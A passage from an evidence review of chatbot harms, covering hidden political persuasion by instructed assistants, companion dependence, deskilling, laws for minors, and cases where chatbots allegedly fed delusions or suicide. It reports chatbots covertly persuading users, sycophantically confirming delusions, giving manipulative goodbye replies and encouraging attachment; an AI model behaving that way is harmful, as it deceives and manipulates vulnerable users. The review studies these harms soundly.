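The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how many votes a chatbot could win in an election. If 5% of the voters in a state of 5 million talked to a chatbot that openly supported one candidate, it would reach 250,000 people. If it gained her 2.1 percentage points among them, as the pro-Harris chatbot did, she would get about 5,000 more votes, or 0.1% of the total. If two thirds of the effect faded before election day, she would get fewer than 2,000. That could decide an extremely close race, but a rival campaign with its own chatbot could cancel some of the gain.

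The 5% is invented, and the real share is hard to find. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for the last week of September 2026, when elections or voting came up in about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude. Requests for advice on how to vote made up about 0.01%. These are shares of conversations, not people. At the 0.51% rate, users who each had 80 conversations over eight weeks would average 0.4 about elections, so at most four in ten would have even one. The true share would be lower because some people ask repeatedly.

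The experiment on basic income didn't test opinions of a well-known candidate. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on polarised issues and in prominent elections, where people's minds are harder to change. But voters also raise those subjects themselves, which would give an assistant more chances to influence them. Someone who asks a trusted assistant whom to vote for may be much easier to influence than someone who comes across a remark about basic income while planning a budget.

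Eight weeks is also short compared with years of daily use. The weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was growing, but the researchers cancelled a planned follow-up because the first result was so small, so they don't know how long the effect lasted. They changed only the assistant's instructions, but a company could also train its model to persuade, or could slant its answers on many subjects at once.

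An experiment on 3,160 volunteers also cannot reproduce the effects of an assistant steering everyone. The participants were more Democratic and more politically engaged than other voters in their states, and they knew they might encounter persuasive material. If a whole population used a slanted assistant, people would also repeat its arguments to one another, which this design could not measure.

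### Would users notice?

A company that wants a bigger effect has to raise politics more often or argue harder, and either makes the attempt easier to detect. Even when the assistant was restrained, people in the hidden-persuasion group were slightly more likely than the control group to think it was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it (all differences were about 0.1 SD). But they did not trust it less overall or use it less during the experiment.

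Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could regularly send chatbots the same questions and look for changes in the answers. Auditors could easily have caught Grok's behaviour this way. They might miss an assistant that argues against each user's opinions, as the one in the experiment did, unless they used test accounts with different political views.

### Do warnings and AI literacy lessons help?

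A short warning can make people harder to persuade. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some participants that chatbots can have instructions to persuade and may present information selectively. All 3,208 participants then talked to a chatbot that tried to change their political views. The warning reduced the change in views by 48% on average, or about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Adding to the warning which side the chatbot would take made no significant difference.

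The warning appeared just before the conversation, so the experiments don't show whether it would still work a week later. Knowing about the attempt doesn't fully protect people, since voters in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). A company that was secretly steering its users would be unlikely to warn them, so the warning would have to come from someone else.

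*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a lesson in which participants played the part of a language model and went through its training, predicting words and choosing the answers that raters would prefer. A comparison group watched a video about the history of AI. Everyone then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money out of them for no stated reason, or steered them towards a particular hotel.

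The lesson reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42%. If half the comparison group had been persuaded, for example, about 37% of those who took the lesson would have been. The study had only 274 participants, its result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045), and it didn't test political persuasion, so the evidence for lessons is weaker than the evidence for warnings.

Resistance to a chatbot's arguments can be harmful when the chatbot is right. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics by arguing for the view most academic economists hold. It was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. Warnings might also make chatbots less effective at talking people out of conspiracy theories. Orchinik and Rand found that their warning did not significantly reduce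 general trust in AI, but they did not test whether people became less likely to accept good arguments.

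## Do people become dependent on chatbots?

Some people find it hard to stop using chatbots, but nobody knows how many. In trials lasting about a month, most participants showed little sign of dependence, and companion chatbots had little measurable effect on mental health. There is better evidence that people learn less when a chatbot does their work for them.

Using AI for company is already common. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults, taken before one such trial. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily. Most of them used general-purpose chatbots like ChatGPT, and few used a companion app.

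### Four weeks with ChatGPT

In one of the best-known trials, researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu et al., 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

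People with the expressive voice used the chatbot for 6.2 minutes a day on average, compared with 4.4 minutes for people with text. For a given amount of use, people with either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than people with text. Those who discussed personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent. The comparisons of loneliness and dependence are weaker than they look, because the researchers adjusted for time spent using the chatbot, which the assigned version had affected. If an expressive voice makes people dependent by getting them to talk for longer, adjusting for time hides that effect.

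The trial also found that people who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' starting scores. This is a correlation, since the researchers didn't assign people different amounts of use, and adjusting for starting scores can't account for events during the trial.

Everyone in the trial used a chatbot. Average loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes. Dependence was low, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week. Even the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about someone who talks to a companion chatbot for four hours every night.

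### Liking and wanting

A smoker may stop enjoying cigarettes and still crave them. Psychologists call the pleasure "liking" and the urge for another "wanting". The two usually go together, but they depend on partly different processes in the brain. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine still lick their lips at a sweet taste, but they won't look for food. According to an influential theory by the psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge, addiction increases wanting without increasing liking.

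This distinction helps show whether heavy use reflects enjoyment or compulsion. If people enjoy a chatbot less each week but want it more, enjoyment is a poor explanation for their continued use.

Kirk and colleagues tested whether chatbots can separate liking from wanting. They used a steering vector, a list of numbers that they added to a model's internal calculations to change its behaviour. (Karvonen and Marks used a related technique to remove information about race and sex from hiring decisions.) The vector made Meta's Llama 3.1 more or less likely to seek a relationship with the user, for example by joking, claiming to have feelings or showing personal interest. The researchers varied the vector's strength to produce five versions of the model, from cold and formal to extremely warm.

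The 2,028 adults each talked to one randomly assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and completed a final survey a month later.

In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points. People's sadness about their conversations ending rose by 1.9 points a week on average, and slightly faster with the warm versions. After a month, people with warm versions were 5.8 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. These effects peaked at a moderate level of warmth, and the warmest version put people off. The typical model released in 2025 was a little over halfway from Llama's default behaviour to that peak, and newer models tended to be warmer than older ones.

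Liking and wanting moved in different directions, but sadness at a conversation ending is an imprecise measure of wanting. Most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the model. Sadness also rose among people who used the cold versions, so part of the increase may have come from losing a daily routine.

Kirk and colleagues also classified participants by how their own liking and wanting changed:

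| | Wanting increased | Wanting did not increase |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking increased** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking decreased** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The study treats wanting the AI more while liking it less as a sign of dependency, and 23.0% of people showed this pattern. But 25% would have shown it if both measures had moved up or down at random. The comparison between versions is better evidence. For every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person showed the pattern (roughly 25% compared with 21%). For emotional conversations with a warm version, compared with political conversations with a cold one, it was one more for every 11.

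Warm versions had no detectable effect on emotional health compared with cold ones, with an estimate of zero and a margin of error of 0.05 SD either way. People who discussed emotional topics ended up with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 SD) than people who discussed politics. However, in a comparison that was not randomised, they did about as well as people who had only one conversation, so the difference may be because talking about politics helped rather than because talking about feelings hurt.

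### Companions and word games

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks chatting with Replika, a popular companion app, or playing *New York Times* word games such as Wordle.

The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. Four weeks after the trial, the researchers asked participants whether they had carried on, and 65 people in each group replied. In the games group, 62% had kept playing after the trial, and 26 people were still playing when asked. In the Replika group, 22% had kept talking to the chatbot, and six people were still using it.

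This is good evidence that not everyone who tries a companion gets hooked. But it measures habit more than dependence. The participants also hadn't sought out a companion, and people who do may respond differently. The researchers identified 31 Replika users as more vulnerable, based on measures such as loneliness, low self-esteem and mental health conditions. These users reported no greater effect on their social lives than the other 47, but with so few people, the researchers could have detected only a large difference.

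Replika users reported a stronger desire for company than the players did after one and two weeks, but not after three. Talking to a chatbot may have made them want to talk to people, or it may have increased their need for company without satisfying it.

### A year on Character.AI

Researchers studying longer use have mostly had to observe people who chose it for themselves. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, an app with many chatbot characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. The surveys measured how far the chatbots were part of users' daily lives, how much users treated them as companions and how much personal information users shared.

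People who scored high on these measures at the start usually still did a year later, and those who scored high at that point had slightly lower well-being. But 108 of the 439 people, about a quarter, had stopped using the chatbots, which would be surprising if most users were dependent.

Zhang and colleagues argue that chatbots lower well-being by taking the place of time with other people. They estimate this effect by multiplying two associations. A user whose chatbot use was 1 SD more intensive spent 0.17 SD less time with others in person, and someone who spent 1 SD more time with others had well-being about 0.14 SD higher:

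0.17 × 0.14 ≈ 0.02 SD

An effect of this size would move someone from the 50th percentile of well-being to about the 51st. Early use also predicted lower well-being indirectly, through continued use, but these effects were 0.02 to 0.03 SD and only just statistically significant. Early use had no significant direct association with later well-being.

Chatbots may not have caused even these small effects. Zhang and colleagues measured time with other people only in the second survey, alongside current chatbot use and well-being, so they can't tell which changed first. The study also lost 63% of its participants, mostly because they had left the platform that recruited them. Those who returned had started with lower well-being and less intensive chatbot use. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but the correction can't account for differences they didn't measure.

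The trials provide little evidence that chatbots replace human company, at least over a month. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, warm versions of the AI had no significant effect on social health, and in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, people who used a sycophantic AI for three weeks did not spend less time with others. Chatbots could still displace human company over several years, or only among the small share of people who use AI companions most.

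### Do companions relieve loneliness?

Talking to a companion chatbot can make people feel less lonely for a while. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who talked to a chatbot every day for a week reported less loneliness after the conversations than before them. In a later working paper summarising the project, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), lead researcher Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School writes that one conversation relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person and more than watching YouTube, mainly because people felt heard. But the benefit did not build up over the week.

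Loneliness also gradually fell in a control group that had no chatbot. The researchers suggest that the daily check-ins may have felt caring. If they had given everyone a chatbot, they would have attributed this improvement to it.

UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a longer experiment, in which 296 first-semester university students spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, talking to a chatbot called Sam, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. Their loneliness fell by about 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Sam improved students' moods more than the journal did but had no more effect on their loneliness.

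The two studies are compatible if a chatbot relieves loneliness for an hour but not for a fortnight. The Canadian researchers suggest that Sam failed because students couldn't do anything for it in return. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to return a person's empathy. De Freitas objects that the human pairs had met briefly beforehand and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. University students also have plenty of people to talk to. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, says a chatbot companion might be more valuable to someone more isolated, such as an elderly person.

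People may start using an AI companion because their lives are becoming lonelier, so observational data can suggest that companions cause loneliness even if they don't. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) used social media posts to compare companion users with three other groups, and found that a measure of loneliness rose by 63% to 106% among companion users relative to those groups. The comparison groups can't fully correct for the reason people started using a companion.

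### Attachment or addiction?

Researchers disagree about what to call these bonds. A review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, led by the psychologists Onour Impram and Attila Szabo, examined 12 studies of social robots and chatbots and found that they demonstrated neither true attachment nor a distinct addiction. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) explains the review's definitions. In psychology, people who are attached to someone want to stay close to them, turn to them for comfort, gain the confidence to explore from them, and feel distressed when separated. The review's definition of problematic use resembles the criteria for gaming disorder, and relying on a chatbot for reassurance is not enough to meet it.

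The review covers few studies and doesn't claim to have found them all. The records of the original search had not survived, so the list of studies had to be checked and reconstructed later. Failing to find proof in 12 studies also doesn't show that nobody is attached or addicted.

De Freitas argues that companion users show all four signs of attachment. Some Replika users keep the app open while they work or talk to it every night before bed. In one survey, users said they felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. Many turn to a companion when they are upset, and some grieve when it changes. The last sign is confidence. Students with a wellness chatbot felt more connected to their university after six weeks than students without one, but De Freitas admits that the evidence for this sign is the weakest.

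The main problem with this argument is that its evidence comes from studies of different people. The interviews about daily routines involved only 14 Replika users, and the students who felt more connected to their university may not have cared much about losing the app. To show that companions are attachment figures in the full sense, researchers would need to find all four signs in the same users.

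Attachment to a chatbot would not show that someone is addicted, because healthy people are attached to their partners and children. De Freitas thinks attachment to an AI could be beneficial and is more worried about companies exploiting it. Companies could exploit it through the manipulative replies that several companion apps give when users say goodbye. De Freitas thinks these replies work partly by making users feel responsible for a distressed companion. Leaving would then be harder, because users would be abandoning someone who seems to need them as well as giving up a source of comfort. Nobody has yet tested that explanation directly.

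The evidence for addiction comes largely from people who say they have a problem. Neuroscience News' *Teens Struggle to Break Up with Their AI Chatbots* describes an analysis of 318 posts by teenagers, which found signs of conflict, withdrawal and relapse. Many said that using chatbots felt helpful at first, but that they later struggled to stop. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) also reports addictive patterns that affect daily life, and suggests that chatbot design may contribute.

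These accounts deserve to be taken seriously even though average dependence in the trials was low, because a trial of a thousand ordinary adults could easily miss a problem that affects one user in 500. But people who post about struggling with chatbots are not a random sample of users, so their posts can't show how common the problem is. Researchers also can't diagnose someone from a post.

*Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* argues on more theoretical grounds that chatbots share features with established behavioural addictions, such as constant availability, quick personalised feedback and little social risk. A good search engine has much the same features, so a case for addiction needs evidence that people lose control of their use and are harmed as a result. Clinical interviews with a random sample of heavy users would provide much better evidence of this than another questionnaire.

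### Grief after an update

A company can change a companion's personality overnight. In February 2023, Replika removed erotic roleplay after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about children. The change also affected adult subscribers outside Italy, and some felt romantically rejected. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which many users found colder.

*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that De Freitas and colleagues analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each change. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Users wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else. Of the posts expressing this kind of loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

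Some of the anger was probably annoyance at losing a paid feature. To separate grief from disappointment, the researchers asked Replika users how they would feel about losing various things. Users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology, including favourite apps and game characters, but less than a pet. They did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed at losing their companion than at losing other technologies.

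These findings show that the loss can be painful, though Reddit users are more devoted than most and the researchers counted words rather than diagnosing anyone. It is less clear whether the pain indicates dependence. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares the reactions to the Replika change to withdrawal, but acknowledges that they may not be clinically diagnosable. People can also grieve without having been addicted, as they do when a dog dies. And while people in withdrawal usually try to get the drug back, a Norwegian study of 25 Replika users, summarised in *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, found that updates could destroy their trust and lead them to give up the relationship.

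### Does relying on AI weaken people's skills?

People can also depend on a chatbot to think for them. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested this with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. During maths practice, some students had only their notes and textbook, some had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and some had a tutoring version that gave hints instead of answers.

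| | Practice score, compared with no AI | Exam score without AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutoring chatbot | 127% higher | About the same |

Students with the ordinary chatbot often asked it for the answer. They did not realise they had learned less, so they had no reason to change how they used it. The tutoring version avoided this harm, but its very large advantage in practice sessions disappeared in the exam. A school that judged either tool by students' homework would have greatly overestimated how much it helped them learn.

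Adults learning a skill for work can have the same problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin at Anthropic gave 52 mostly junior programmers a task that used an unfamiliar code library. Those who could use an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who could not, and they were not significantly faster. Those who asked the assistant to explain things did much better on the quiz than those who had it write the code.

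That last difference was not randomised, and people who are better at learning may ask better questions. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports a similar link in board games. People who did not consider themselves skilled at Connect Four or Othello solved a puzzle, some with an AI assistant, and then tried similar puzzles alone. Among those who had the assistant, how they talked to it predicted how well they did without it.

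The students and programmers failed to gain a skill. The best-known evidence of people losing a skill they already had comes from medicine and involves image-recognition software rather than a chatbot. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths in the bowel. When working without AI, the doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so a change in patients or workload might explain some of the fall.

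Losing a skill does little harm if the tool is always available and always right, and few people regret being worse at long division. The loss is more serious when someone needs the skill to notice the tool's mistakes. A programmer who never learned how a library works will struggle to check the AI's code. In Shen and Tamkin's quiz, the largest gap was on questions about finding errors.

### Rules on companion chatbots for minors

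In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media that De Freitas cites, 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion and 13% used one daily. A third had chosen to discuss something important or serious with an AI companion instead of a person.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to companion chatbots. When a company knows a user is a minor, it must tell them that the chatbot is an AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take steps to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for them. New York requires companies to regularly remind users of all ages that a companion chatbot is not human. Character.AI went further and barred under-18s from open-ended conversations in November 2025, after families sued it over the suicides of young users.

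Virginia's legislature sent two bills for further study in 2026, including one specifically on companion chatbots and minors. The *Supplementary Report* (2026) from the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) favours rules about design features over rules about content. It also says legislators should review what each law achieves after it takes effect.

No published study appears to have measured whether these rules reduce dependence. The companionship trials did not include schoolchildren, so applying their results to a 14-year-old involves some guesswork.

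Reminders every three hours seem unlikely to help much. Even the heaviest user in Fang and colleagues' trial averaged less than half an hour a day, so would rarely, if ever, have seen one. Reminding people that they are talking to software may not help either. Most participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial did not believe that AI is conscious, but many were still sad when their conversations ended.

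Rules about design have slightly more support. Warm versions of the AI made people about 6 points sadder about conversations ending than cold ones did, so limiting warmth should reduce attachment a little. Developers also seem able to control how a chatbot responds to a user who is becoming attached. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) had a language model play adults who grew steadily more attached to and reliant on a chatbot. Six of the eight chatbots encouraged attachment and reliance significantly more with these users than with a control user. Chatbots from the same company behaved similarly, which suggests that the company's training matters more than the size of the model. However, the two language models that graded the conversations reached opposite conclusions in 10 of 24 comparisons, so the ranking of the chatbots is more reliable than the size of the effects.

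A ban for minors could reduce use much more than either kind of rule, if companies can tell who is under 18. It could also hurt teenagers who are already attached to a chatbot. The Replika change that caused so much distress also began as an attempt to protect children. Companies could easily give these teenagers a few weeks' notice to wind down their use, though nobody has tested whether this helps.

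American states are adopting these rules at different times, so researchers could compare teenagers in states that have a law with those in states that don't have one yet, much as Braghieri and colleagues compared colleges that had Facebook with colleges that didn't have it yet. They would need to start surveying teenagers before the next laws take effect.

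## Can chatbots contribute to delusions or suicide?

Chatbots can probably strengthen delusions in people who are already vulnerable, and several families allege in court that a chatbot contributed to a suicide. Nobody knows how often either happens. Hopkins, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, discuss reports of deaths among teenagers who had used chatbots heavily, and say that researchers have not established a direct causal link. (Anyone having thoughts of suicide can call or text 988 in the United States, or call Samaritans on 116 123 in the UK and Ireland.)

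### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in early 2024 after becoming deeply attached to chatbots on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. She alleged that the app lacked proper safeguards and that his relationship with the chatbots drew him away from his family. She also alleged that a chatbot responded inadequately when he mentioned self-harm and later encouraged him to take his life.

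The defendants argued that the US Constitution protects a chatbot's output as free speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let the case go ahead, saying she was "not prepared" to treat the output as speech at that stage, according to an Associated Press report republished by the Free Speech Center. She also allowed claims against Google for its alleged role in developing the chatbots.

In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle this case and four others, as Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. They did not immediately disclose the terms. The court then dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or ask to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, so no jury weighed the evidence on what caused Sewell's death.

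### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in August for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, a claim that doesn't require proof of carelessness. They allege that ChatGPT coached their son to kill himself. They also allege that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

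OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In a court filing, the company says the chatbot directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he told it he had experienced recurring suicidal thoughts for years before first using it, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

Those facts would not settle the case even if both are true. A chatbot can recommend a helpline a hundred times and still do harm in other replies, and people with a long history of suicidal thoughts may be the most vulnerable to a bad reply. But harmful replies alone wouldn't prove that Adam would have lived without them. On the day the parents sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most*, which said the company was working to keep its safeguards reliable in long conversations. The company also acknowledged that its filters had sometimes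 missed content they should have blocked, usually because they rated it as less serious than it was.

In February 2026 a judge combined the case with 11 others against OpenAI and paused them all until a trial judge took over. Adam's father had opposed this and OpenAI had supported it, according to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026). In August the new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports. The case does not appear to have a trial date yet.

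In October, the plaintiffs' lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) helped file more suits, over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who they say had no history of mental health problems, and over two adults who they say developed psychosis and are now recovering. Eight states also sued OpenAI that week, following Florida in June. The states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They may therefore be able to win without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death. OpenAI replied that its protections for young users lead the industry and that no system is perfect, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

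### How a conversation could feed a delusion

A delusion is a false belief that someone holds firmly despite strong evidence against it. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality that often includes delusions. Journalists use "AI psychosis" for cases where delusions grow during long conversations with a chatbot, but the term is not a medical diagnosis.

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explanation. The title refers to a psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. Suppose someone's colleagues go to lunch without them, and the person asks a chatbot whether they were left out on purpose.

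1. The user looks for confirmation. People give more weight to evidence that fits what they already believe, a tendency that psychologists have documented for decades. People with psychosis also tend to reach confident conclusions from very little evidence.
2. The chatbot agrees. Cheng and colleagues showed that chatbots take the user's side more often than strangers do in everyday conflicts. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 16 scripted conversations with users who were developing delusions. The models tended to go along with the delusions, and in 51 of the 128 conversations they never suggested getting help.
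3. The chatbot adapts. Before each reply, the software gives the model the conversation so far, and the model writes something that fits it. After two hours of talk about plots at work, a reply about plots fits better than it would have at the start. Memory features can carry the theme into new conversations.
4. The user takes the reply as independent confirmation, although the chatbot is largely working from what the user told it. Glickman and Sharot's participants picked up a biased system's judgements in this way, but they were judging faces and had no personal stake in the answer.

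The user is then more certain in the next message, and the cycle repeats. Dohnány et al. add that a user who becomes attached to the chatbot may see less of other people, who might have suggested that the user's colleagues had just forgotten.

That last part has less support. In one cited study, people's beliefs shifted more when they thought the chatbot was intelligent, while thinking it was conscious mattered less. If that holds for delusions too, reminding users that a chatbot is not human might not help, since they may trust it precisely because it is a machine.

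### Testing the loop

Dohnány and colleagues simulated 300 conversations of ten turns each. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played a worker with some degree of paranoia about a missed lunch, and another played a chatbot with one of six personalities, from inquisitive to paranoid. A third copy rated the paranoia in every message from 1 to 10. Each extra unit of paranoia in the user's message predicted 0.45 units more in the chatbot's reply, and each extra unit in the reply predicted 0.37 units more in the user's next message.

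These numbers show influence in both directions, but they don't by themselves produce a spiral:

0.45 × 0.37 ≈ 0.17

If paranoia passed only from one speaker to the other, about a sixth of any increase would return after a full exchange, and the increase would soon die out. For paranoia to keep growing, the speakers must also retain much of their own from earlier. A person with a delusion may well do that, but having a language model play the person can't show whether they do. The researchers had also told some of the chatbots to be paranoid. They accept that the simulation provides little evidence about human thinking and call many parts of their account speculative.

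Allan Brooks's case is one of the 12 that the California court combined. According to Hill and Freedman (2025) of the *New York Times*, Brooks spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking to ChatGPT and came to believe he had made a revolutionary mathematical discovery. He asked the chatbot dozens of times whether it was real, and the chatbot reassured him. He began to doubt the discovery after he described it to Google's Gemini, which did not have the earlier conversation as context and replied that the discovery was very unlikely to be real. This fits the idea that the accumulated conversation was part of the problem, though the two chatbots also differed in other ways.

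Two of Dohnány's co-authors describe similar cases among patients with emerging psychosis or mania at their own clinics in the UK, but don't say how many. In Denmark, Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched the health records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 whose chatbot use might have harmed them, most often by worsening delusions. That is fewer than one in a thousand, but staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, so they probably missed many cases.

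Case reports can't show whether the chatbot use or the delusion came first. Someone entering a manic episode sleeps little, has grand ideas and talks for hours, so a three-week conversation with a chatbot may be an early symptom. Patients had delusions about radio and television long before chatbots existed. Unlike a television, though, a chatbot replies, and by agreeing with a delusion it could make an episode longer or more severe even if it didn't start the episode.

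### How many users are in distress?

*OpenAI enhances ChatGPT’s responses to mental health concerns* gives OpenAI's October 2025 estimates of the share of ChatGPT users who show signs of serious distress in a given week. The company had about 800 million weekly users at the time and about 1.2 billion by September 2026. The last column applies the 2025 shares to the 2026 user count, which assumes that the shares have not changed.

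| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, of 800 million | People, of 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

These are large numbers of people but not obviously high rates. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that about one person in 300 has schizophrenia, only one of the conditions that cause psychosis. OpenAI's figure is about one in 1,400. But most people with psychosis don't reveal it to a chatbot in any given week, so the lower figure doesn't mean ChatGPT users are healthier than other people.

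The available figures on suicidal planning cover different periods. OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of ChatGPT users is weekly, while in a US government survey, about 1.5% of adults said they had made a suicide plan during 2022. OpenAI's yearly figure would still be 0.15% if the same users showed signs of suicidal planning every week, but 7.8% (0.15% × 52) if they were different users each week. The survey figure lies between the two, so the comparison can't show whether ChatGPT users are at higher or lower risk than other people. No comparable population figure exists for attachment to a chatbot.

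Even a high rate wouldn't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. People in distress look for someone to talk to, and a chatbot is free and available at any hour. Worldwide, about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 of 800 million users would die by suicide in a year even if ChatGPT had no effect, and some would have talked to it about how they felt. If ChatGPT raised or lowered the rate by 1%, about 720 more or fewer users would die each year, but OpenAI's counts would not reveal the change.

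News coverage often misses this distinction. In *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions*, Harrison Dupré (2026) describes a paper that drew on existing research and linked emotional relationships with chatbots to worse symptoms and self-harm. But the article's headline was that chatbots "appear to be causing" serious harm.

### Conversations that could distort someone's beliefs

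In Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, rather than for symptoms in users. They used a language model to classify about 1.5 million conversations with Claude. About one in 1,300 had the potential to severely distort beliefs, for example because Claude confirmed that someone was being persecuted. The rate was about one in 2,100 for value judgements and one in 6,000 for actions. Milder potential distortions were much more common.

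Even one in 1,300 would come to about 77,000 conversations in every 100 million. The classifier measured only the potential for distortion, because the researchers couldn't see what users believed before or after the conversations. Anthropic was also studying its own product, though it published an unflattering result.

Users tended to rate conversations with more potential for distortion higher than others. When people seemed to have acted on Claude's value judgements or advice, their ratings fell, which suggests that some regretted it. Those who seemed to have acted on false beliefs kept giving high ratings, as one would expect if they still held those beliefs. User ratings are therefore least useful for detecting the most serious cases.

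### Evidence that chatbots help

Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used the chatbot Replika, and 30 of them said without being asked that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. These accounts have the same weakness as the lawsuits, since nobody can know what would have happened without the chatbot. The survey also reached only people who were still using the app, while the lawsuits concern people for whom things went badly, so neither shows the balance of benefit and harm among all users.

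Trials of chatbots designed for therapy provide stronger evidence of benefit. Hopkins and colleagues cite two recent analyses that combined randomised trials and found that such chatbots may reduce symptoms of depression and anxiety. In one of the best-known trials, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) gave about half of 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders four weeks' access to Therabot, a chatbot trained on conversations written by experts. The rest went on a waiting list. Depression scores fell by 6.1 points on a 27-point scale in the Therabot group and by 2.6 in the waiting-list group.

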